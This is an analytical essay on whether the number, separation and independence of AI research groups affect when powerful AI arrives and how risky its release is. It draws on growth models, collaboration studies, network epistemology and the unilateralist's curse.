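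This complicates forecasts such as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Trammell also thinks a technological explosion is likely, but he argues that nobody can predict its timing from past growth in researchers and algorithms alone.

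The argument is weaker for ordinary hiring. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so doubling today's human workforce would not necessarily reach his ceiling. He doesn't estimate where the ceiling is, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and seeing when extra agents start to repeat one another's work.

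### Whether people or compute set the pace

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments as well as to train the final model. If a shortage of compute is holding them back, hiring more of them will mostly make them wait longer for chips. But a larger staff might design experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer or smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far people can replace compute. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace one input with the other, they should shift strongly towards whichever is getting cheaper.

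Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between people and compute. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, each can replace the other fairly easily. Their basic model gave 2.58, so people appeared to be a good substitute for compute.

Their other model accounted for experiments getting larger. As the leading AI models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may need more compute, so cheaper chips do not necessarily make experiments cheaper. When they measured the input as the number of experiments near the size of a leading model, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

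If people and compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, doubling the staff without adding compute raises research effort by about 47%. Increasing the staff tenfold multiplies research effort by about 4.6. At an elasticity of zero, neither increase in staff raises research effort.

The data are too poor to choose between these models. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not by itself bias the estimate of substitution, but a ratio that changed over the decade could. Cunningham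 and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much progress they would expect with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

Many forecasts use an intermediate model with an elasticity of 1, in which each input has a fixed weight. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labour's weight at OpenAI was about 0.67, which means that doubling the staff alone raises research effort by 59%. Spending data suggest a lower weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In their framework, an input's share of spending equals its weight if companies spend efficiently, so labour's weight would be about one third and doubling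 the staff would raise research effort by only 26%.

These increases are in research effort, and λ determines how much they speed up progress. With a labour weight of 0.67 and a λ of 0.75, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. With a weight of one third and a λ of 0.2, doubling the staff makes it only about 5% faster. A ten-year wait would fall to between about 7 and 9.5 years. This range is very rough, since it combines estimates from different fields and leaves out the possibility that extra people achieve nothing without extra compute.

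*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a revision of an earlier model in which labour was the only input to software progress. Adding compute for experiments delayed the predicted arrival of an AI as productive as a large staff of expert programmers by about a year.

Compute is also a problem for the claim that only headcount matters, because more of it can speed up research without more researchers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed. The example assumes this relationship, but few people would expect the same researchers to make no extra progress with four times the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the companies' staff, so counting only people leaves out a large part of what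 is changing.

The researchers' skill also matters. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, argues that better choices yield more progress from each unit of compute. When chips are scarce, one person who can tell which experiments are worth running may be more valuable than several who can only carry them out.

### Who is being counted

The headcounts in these studies cannot be split into capability researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, and safety researchers, who try to make them less dangerous. Whitfill and Wu's figures, from the business database PitchBook, count researchers, engineers and operations staff together. Cunningham and colleagues note the same weakness in the data and ask companies to publish more detailed figures. Multiplying a company's total staff by a guess at the share who work on safety would not give a reliable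 estimate.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an AI company that spends half its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. The 10-to-1 ratio of capability to safety compute is an assumption, and the ratio of people could be quite different because some safety work needs very little compute.

To see why the split matters, suppose 1,000 capability researchers would build a powerful AI in ten years while 100 safety researchers work on making it safe, and that λ is 0.5 for both groups. The last column gives the safety progress made by the time the AI arrives, with the starting case set at 100.

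| Change in staff | Years until powerful AI | Safety progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 100 |
| Twice as many capability researchers | 7.1 | 71 |
| Twice as many safety researchers | 10.0 | 141 |
| Twice as many of both | 7.1 | 100 |

Doubling the capability staff adds 1,000 people and reduces the safety work done in time by 29%, while doubling the safety staff adds only 100 people and increases it by 41%. If both double, the AI arrives almost three years earlier with the same amount of safety work done, because the safety researchers work faster but have less time.

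### Safety work that speeds up AI

The table leaves out any effect of safety research on capabilities, though there often is one. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to teach an AI goals that are hard to write down. It also helped companies turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and they can spend that revenue on more chips for research.

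If there are far fewer safety researchers than capability researchers, an ordinary amount of spillover from safety work into capabilities makes little difference to when powerful AI arrives. Some people nevertheless conclude that safety research can be counterproductive. Suppose each safety researcher in the example advances capabilities half as much as a capability researcher does. Doubling the safety staff would then bring the AI forward by about three months, but the safety progress made before it arrives would still rise by 38%.

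The objection is stronger for rare breakthroughs, because a single method can matter far more than its inventors' share of the workforce would suggest. If each safety researcher sped up capabilities ten times as much as a capability researcher, doubling the safety staff would bring powerful AI almost two years sooner and increase safety progress by only 15%. The contribution of any real method is hard to estimate, because companies that wanted useful chatbots might soon have found something similar without the safety researchers.

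### Earlier arrival and worse outcomes

Adding researchers probably brings powerful AI sooner, but by less than in proportion to their number, and perhaps by very little if they get no extra compute. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the one in the forum thread. The studies of λ don't measure whether the resulting AI is dangerous.

Powerful AI arriving sooner could still make the outcome worse, even if safety staff grew as fast as other staff. Trammell's point that some experiments have to wait for earlier ones applies to safety research too. If researchers need to build a safeguard, watch how it fails and try again, a larger team can't fully make up for three lost years. Governments would also have less time to pass laws and train inspectors, and hiring more AI researchers wouldn't speed that up.

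## Does distance between researchers change what they discover?

Separating researchers can slow them down by cutting them off from one another's ideas, but it can also lead them to discoveries that a well-connected field would miss. Either effect would contradict the strict headcount claim, which implies that the same people would discover the same things however they were separated. The estimates of λ don't account for these effects because they treat everyone in a field as one pool, wherever they work.

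### Five land masses

The longest test of whether distance changes what people discover began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea level and flooded land bridges. The people of the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) treated the flooding as a natural experiment.

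In Kremer's model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone in contact with the inventor can use the result. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people in contact. Better technology feeds more people, who invent more. If the five regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest should have pulled ahead.

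| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without any of those tools |
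| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | None | 0 | None, as the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area exactly. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

This result favours headcount only if that means the number of people in contact with one another. A Tasmanian in 1500 was one of about 420 million people in the world but could learn from only a few thousand of them. Having five separate places to invent things did not help either, because people in the Old World could not use what Americans discovered.

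Kremer's equation also shows how much a split could reduce population growth. Suppose the sea had divided the Old World into two equal halves in 10,000 BC. The total population would have been the same at the start, but each half would have improved its technology half as fast. By 1500, the equation gives about 0.06 people per km² in each half, roughly one-eightieth of the actual density. The difference is so large because it compounds for 11,500 years. The exact number is unreliable, since the same equation predicts a density of 0.056 for the Americas in 1500, less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate.

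The odds of 1 in 24 make chance an unlikely explanation, but several other theories would predict the same ranking, because a larger land mass has more kinds of plants, animals and climates as well as more people. It also has more settlements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of people from the effect of the number of places within each connected region.

Archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case in particular. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued that the archaeological record does not fit models in which population drives technology. Tasmanians lost the ability to make simple bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* points out that they still made stone tools, clothes and canoes. That paper also describes an experiment in which people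 made paper planes after studying earlier ones. The planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could copy one predecessor, but not when they could copy two or four, perhaps because people had too many designs to remember.

Some evidence also supports Kremer. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. Other causes may explain most of the variation, but these results are hard to reconcile with the view that population makes no difference.

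### Teams spread over several cities

No modern researcher is as isolated as the Tasmanians were. A closer comparison is between teams that share a city and teams that don't. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) makes this comparison using 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020.

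They used later citations to tell breakthroughs from incremental work. If later papers cite a paper but ignore the earlier work it drew on, it has probably displaced that work. The disruption score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B is the number that cite both it and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If these are 30, 20 and 50, D is 0.1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues counted any paper or patent with a score above zero as disruptive.

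| Comparison | Team in one city | Remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, members over 600 km apart | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, all remote teams, after adjustment | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, members over 600 km apart | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, all remote teams, after adjustment | 58.2% | 56.5% |

The adjusted figures compare work by the same authors and control for differences such as field, period, team size and experience. With these adjustments, the gap shrinks to 0.9 percentage points for papers and 1.7 for patents, or 3% to 4% in relative terms. It shrinks partly because the adjusted figures include teams less than 600 km apart. But even remote teams within one time zone had an unadjusted gap of 4 points for papers, so most of the raw difference reflects who works remotely and what they work on.

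Lin and colleagues also examined 89,575 papers whose authors had listed their contributions. The same scientists had a 63% chance of helping to conceive the research when they worked with people in their own city and a 51% chance when they worked remotely. Their chance of performing experiments barely changed, at 42% and 43%. Distance seems to interfere more with conceiving a project than with carrying it out.

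*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) follows the same teams before and after they split up, which should give a clearer answer. It uses teams that published in more than one year. A team was 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce highly disruptive work when its members were at different institutions, compared with an average chance of about 10%. The gap disappeared after 2010, and after 2015 split teams had a small advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute this change to video calls, shared documents and other remote-work tools, and they found a smaller gap where more people had broadband.

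That reversal conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found a penalty in every period. The definitions differ, since Chen and colleagues treat two universities in the same city as separate places and count only the top tenth of work as disruptive. The years after 2015 are the most relevant to AI, but papers from those years have had the least time to collect citations, so the reversal is less certain than the long-run average.

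Evidence from the pandemic is weaker. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.6 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. The average distance between co-authors rose sharply after 2021, while papers on subjects other than COVID-19 began to receive fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suspect that losing face-to-face contact made the research worse, but many other things changed in those years. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, was surprised by the result. He told Physics World (*Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests*) that remote teams had historically done more impactful but less innovative work.

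Results for commercial software are more favourable to remote work. Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, compared mobile apps whose developers had started advertising remote jobs with apps whose developers had not yet started. Remote work increased major releases by 10.0% and new features by 11.1%, and the share of features copied from other apps stayed the same. The gains were larger for teams with experience of open-source projects, where people are used to dividing software into parts they can write separately. But remote hiring also allowed teams to grow, so some of the improvement may come from their larger size.

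Very little of this evidence concerns AI directly. Lin and colleagues excluded conference papers, which make up much of what AI researchers publish. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of AI publications from 2001 to 2019, found that distance made researchers less likely to start working together, although closeness in the co-author network could partly make up for it. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024), articles by international teams averaged 253 citations and those from a single country averaged 218. That sample included only highly cited articles, so the comparison can't show whether distance makes such articles rarer.

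### How less contact can help

Researchers who share all their results are all exposed to the same unlucky ones. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives an example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The new one is better, but they don't know that. Each tests whichever treatment seems more promising, so only two of them, C and D, try the new one, because they think it has a more than 50% chance of being better.

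Both experiments happen to come out slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 40/60, or two thirds. Anyone who sees both results multiplies the odds by four ninths.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
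|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If they share their results, all four end up below 50% and go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's experiment, she would have stayed above 50% and run another test, which might have corrected the error.

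Zollman then simulated small communities of scientists, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Communities in which everyone saw all the results settled on the better option less often than those arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to settle. Across all possible networks of six scientists, the success rate ranged only from about 80% to 90%, while the slowest networks took several times as long as the fastest.

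Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that this gain in reliability holds only for some values of the model's parameters. The medical example suggests one reason. If each experiment had a 10% chance of misleading the researchers, instead of 40%, both would mislead them only 1% of the time, so keeping results from one another would prevent very few mistakes.

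*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) found a larger benefit in an experiment with 144 students. Teams of six tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Two routes led to better remedies, and each discovery on a route unlocked the ingredient needed for the next. After three discoveries, a team could go further only by combining ingredients from both routes.

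In 12 of the teams, all members saw each other's results after each of the 72 attempts. Each of the other 12 teams worked as three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three attempts at a time.

None of the fully connected teams reached the third discovery on both routes. Seven of the 12 partly connected teams did, and all seven then combined them. Even with so few teams, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected teams did better at first, but their members quickly copied whoever was ahead, and on average the team found its best remedy after only 35 attempts. Isolation didn't guarantee variety. In a quarter of the partly connected teams, all three pairs took the same route, which is the share one would expect if each pair had chosen by tossing a coin.

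The task was designed to reward variety, since nobody could finish it without both routes. Copying was also effortless in the experiment, but in the real world Derex and Boyd expect small isolated groups to lose knowledge and innovate more slowly. They mention that well-connected groups did better in an earlier experiment, where players could jump to any solution at any time.

Too much separation also causes trouble in the models. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that scientists with limited information and extreme initial beliefs may never agree on the better theory. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) conclude that intermediate separation is best for accumulating knowledge. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups did best overall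 when members saw one another's solutions only every third round.

A field can get this benefit without distance. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues) argues that many things can preserve a variety of solutions for long enough to be useful, including people being slow to change their minds. A research director could get a similar result by telling two teams on the same corridor to work separately for six months.

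### When ideas travel freely

Distance between researchers could delay powerful AI if building it requires many people to combine their ideas. But if the usual methods can't produce it, distance could speed its arrival by making it more likely that someone is trying something else. An unusual method might lead to a safer kind of AI or to a dangerous one that nobody has prepared for.

Both effects depend on how well the separation keeps ideas from spreading. Derex and Boyd argue that separation should matter only if ideas spread between groups more slowly than the groups produce them. In two of the partly connected teams in their experiment, the pairs began on different routes but converged on one as soon as they were in contact.

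AI researchers can read a paper on the day it appears, download its code and take what they know to a new employer. A significant new method may take months to develop but only days to spread. Researchers in ten cities are therefore much more like the fully connected teams than the isolated pairs. The same could be true of researchers on Mars, because messages from Earth would arrive within minutes.

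Where papers, code and staff move freely, distance is therefore more likely to delay discoveries slightly than to change what is discovered. If Lin and colleagues' adjusted penalty applies to AI, and progress is proportional to the number of disruptive results, making every single-city team remote would lengthen a ten-year wait by about four to six months. If Chen and colleagues are right about the years since 2015, there would be no delay. Either way, somebody would be about as likely to take an unusual route, because everyone would still be reading the same papers.

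National borders may separate researchers more than distance does. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) maps which countries' AI researchers write papers together more often than chance would predict. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had such links with 46 countries on several continents, and China with 17, mainly neighbours and allies. Two partly separate networks could develop different methods, although counts of joint papers don't show whether they have.

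Secrecy can isolate researchers at any distance. Two companies on the same street that hide their methods from each other may influence each other's discoveries less than two universities on different continents that publish everything. The companies' research would stay separate even if they moved into the same building, because each company's management has decided to keep its methods secret.

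## How many groups can go ahead on their own judgement?

Companies that keep their methods secret from one another also decide separately whether a system is safe enough to build or release. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, more separate decisions mean more chances that one of them will make a serious mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

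"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported some. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two for hunting and expected them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if every other landowner had thought rabbits were a bad idea, Austin could still have brought them in on his own.

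### How the risk grows with the number of groups

In the model, N groups consider the same action, such as releasing a powerful AI. The action has a true value V to the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each group relies on an estimate, which is V plus a random error, and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no group is biased towards acting.

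Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group then goes ahead by mistake only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 16%. All N groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Groups deciding separately | Slightly harmful action (V = −0.5) | Harmful action (V = −1) | Very harmful action (V = −2) |
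|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

With enough groups, a mistake becomes almost certain in every column. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the only exception is when there is a limit on how wrong a group can be and the action is worse than that limit.

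*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that striving to build AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety. The unilateralist's curse can arise without such a race. In the model, all the groups are equally cautious, and the one that acts is the one with the largest error in favour of acting. Putting careful people in charge of every AI company would therefore not remove the problem.

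### Who counts towards N

Suppose 1,000 researchers work for one organisation at four sites, and head office makes the final decision. N is 1, and the chance of a mistaken go-ahead when V is −1 is 16%. If the same people work for four independent companies in one city, N is 4 and the chance is 50%. It stays at 50% if the companies move to four continents. So N counts neither people nor sites. The strict headcount claim fails because the same 1,000 people can produce either result.

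The number of people can still affect p, and having more people may lower it. An organisation that averages estimates from all its researchers should judge better than one that asks only a few. If the researchers' errors were independent, having four times as many of them would halve the organisation's typical error and reduce its chance of a mistake from 16% to 2.3%. By the same logic, splitting the 1,000 researchers into four companies would double each company's typical error and raise the chance that at least one makes a mistake to 77%. The real effect is presumably much smaller, since colleagues share many assumptions and executives don't always listen to them.

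In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide how widely to release a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of its model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but concluded that a broad release would not be responsible. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations and expected it to be 6 to 18 months before another company released anything similar. By early May, OpenAI was offering the public GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, with strict guardrails.

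OpenAI's release may have been the right decision, especially if the guardrails worked, so it isn't necessarily a case of the curse. But the release shows how little one company's restraint achieves when another can decide differently a month later.

### Groups that allow for the curse

A group that knows about the curse can require a higher estimate before it acts. Its decision matters only if every other group holds back, since otherwise the action happens anyway. If the others all hold back, their estimates must have been less favourable, which suggests that the group's own estimate is too high.

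How far to raise the threshold depends on the number of groups. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold on the assumption that the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, one group should act on any estimate above zero, two groups should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. The table compares this policy with some alternatives.

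| Who decides | Chance that a harmful action (V = −1) happens | Chance that a good action (V = +1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Four groups, each acting on any estimate above 0 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Four groups, each acting on any estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| Four groups acting on their average estimate | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Four groups, each with a veto | 0.1% | 50.1% |

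Four groups that raise their thresholds do better than a single group at both avoiding the harmful action and taking the good one, because they have four estimates between them instead of one. The harm therefore comes from each group acting as though it were alone, not from having several groups.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) showed that groups with the same goals would have no reason to abandon such a policy. If identical groups can't communicate, the best strategy they could all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, so no group could improve the expected result by switching strategy on its own. This is no longer guaranteed if the groups care about their own success as well as the common good, as competing companies do.

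The groups also have to know how many of them there are. If four groups each believe there are only two, they will use a threshold of 0.54, and the chance of the harmful action will rise from 8.8% to 22.5%. A secret AI project could therefore make other developers too bold even if it never released anything.

There is also good evidence that people don't make this kind of correction reliably. In the *winner's curse*, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction and pays too much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reviews experiments in which this mistake persisted despite high stakes and moderate experience, and faded only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts in their jobs, did no better than students. Nobody has experience deciding whether to release an AGI, so AI developers will probably behave like inexperienced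 bidders.

### Sharing information

If the four groups pool their evidence by averaging their estimates, their errors partly cancel out, and the chance of the harmful action falls further, to 2.3%.

Sharing assumptions is less useful than sharing evidence because it doesn't improve any group's judgement. If half the variance in each group's error came from a shared belief about, say, how reliable a popular safety test is, the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead would still fall from 50% to about 37%, because the groups, like projects that share a flaw, would have fewer separate chances to make a mistake.

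AI companies have commercial reasons not to share evidence, and some evidence may be too dangerous to spread. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people often disagree even after seeing the same facts, and they suggest a majority vote in that case. With five groups, a vote would cut the chance of the harmful action from 58% to about 3%.

As they note, people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means may be biased in its favour. This seems a serious problem for AI, because someone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company to build it. If this selection added 1 to every group's estimate, a single group would take the harmful action half the time, and at least one of four groups would take it 94% of the time. A vote among the companies would not correct the bias.

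### Vetoes and the case for acting alone

Giving every group a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic group now decides. In the table, a good action then happens only half the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

The US government came close to using a veto over AI models in June 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it decided to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users and should not become permanent.

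The model partly supports both sides. Suppose four companies decide separately, but a government that is as error-prone as each company must also approve the action. The chance that the harmful action goes ahead falls from 50% to about 8%. The chance that the good one goes ahead also falls, from almost 100% to 84%, which is the kind of loss OpenAI complains about.

A national government can do this only for companies under its control. If a second country had its own four companies and its own reviewer, the chance that the harmful action happened somewhere would be about 15%. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about relying on national laws, since the country with the most favourable view of an action is most likely to allow it.

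Some critics object to discouraging people from acting alone. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that such people have often done a great deal of good, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It also argues that most people are already too reluctant to defy their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might have made history worse, but reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

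In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. If a researcher finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects, she should usually pass it on for further testing, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. The curse matters most when there is no later check, which he thinks is likely with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. This also seems the best answer to the historical objection, because society could learn from and correct most past mistakes.

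### What one employee can do

Training a leading AI model requires a company, but one employee may be enough to reveal how to do it. For leaks and publications, N is therefore the number of people who know the secret, so the risk again depends on headcount.

Suppose a leak would be so harmful (V = −3) that only about one person in 740 would mistakenly think it a good idea. If only the heads of four companies could authorise it, the chance of a leak would be 0.5%. If 1,000 employees could each leak the secret alone, the chance would be 74%, whether they worked for one company or four and wherever they lived. Restricting the secret to 50 of them would cut the chance to 6.5%. These figures are probably too high, because colleagues don't judge independently and someone who favours a leak may still fear prosecution. Being able to act alone also lets employees expose dangers that their managers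 would rather hide.

The groups able to reveal a secret can also include outsiders who work it out for themselves. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

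Employees can also leave to start a new group, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Their departure added nobody to the field but created another organisation that could decide for itself. In the model, going from one group to two raises the chance of the harmful action from 16% to 29%, and going from four to five raises it from 50% to 58%. A larger workforce contains more potential founders, so it can raise N over time even if everyone starts in one organisation. Founders who leave because they think their employer is careless may well be more careful, but they add another decision unless the old employer stops.

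Staff who are worried about safety can leave without founding a new organisation. In November 2026 AI researchers and commentators were arguing about a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). It calls for employees who think their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology to quit at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it and would rather the more careful companies stayed ahead and used their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to racing because "we are the good guys".

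Resignations of this kind leave N unchanged, but they could raise p at the company that loses its most worried staff. Public warnings might lower p everywhere by persuading other developers and governments that the danger is real. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether managers listened to those employees before they left.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a whole company could also pause its work on more capable models, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody else followed. Removing one of four groups at random would cut the chance of the harmful action from 50% to 40%. But the company that volunteers to pause is probably the one least likely to have gone ahead, and removing a group that would have held back anyway doesn't lower that chance. The pause would then reduce the risk mainly by leading others to pause too.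 According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition stating that competitive pressure keeps individual companies from slowing down and calling for an international way to slow AI development.

### When more people can build it alone

Many more groups could go ahead on their own judgement if building an AGI no longer took a company. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, considers a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal thought this most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI and progress depends more on software than on computing power. It would also be more likely if individuals' access to computing power grew quickly and organisations were bad at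 keeping their software secret.

Training costs support part of this picture. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and can now cost about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Other estimates concern the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several that imply it falls about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much faster fall by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least training. That result depends partly on how its author chose to weight each level.

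At the frontier, by contrast, costs are rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few groups can pay that much, and employees who leave to start a rival have to find investors who will pay it.

The number of groups able to build a given system can therefore grow quickly while the number able to build the best system stays small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 calculations by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 new models a year trained with at least a tenth as many calculations as the largest. These are counts of models, and one developer may produce several.

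Suppose the first dangerous AGI costs $10 billion to train. The table shows how long the cost of an equivalent system would take to fall to what many companies, and then many individuals, could afford.

| Fall in cost per year | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 4-fold | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 |

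The last three rows assume that the money needed depends on the computing power needed, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait. The wait would also be shorter if somebody published or stole the trained model.

So Bergal's scenario looks unlikely for the first AGI but quite plausible a few years later. She mentions a related possibility, in which somebody builds a safe AGI first but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

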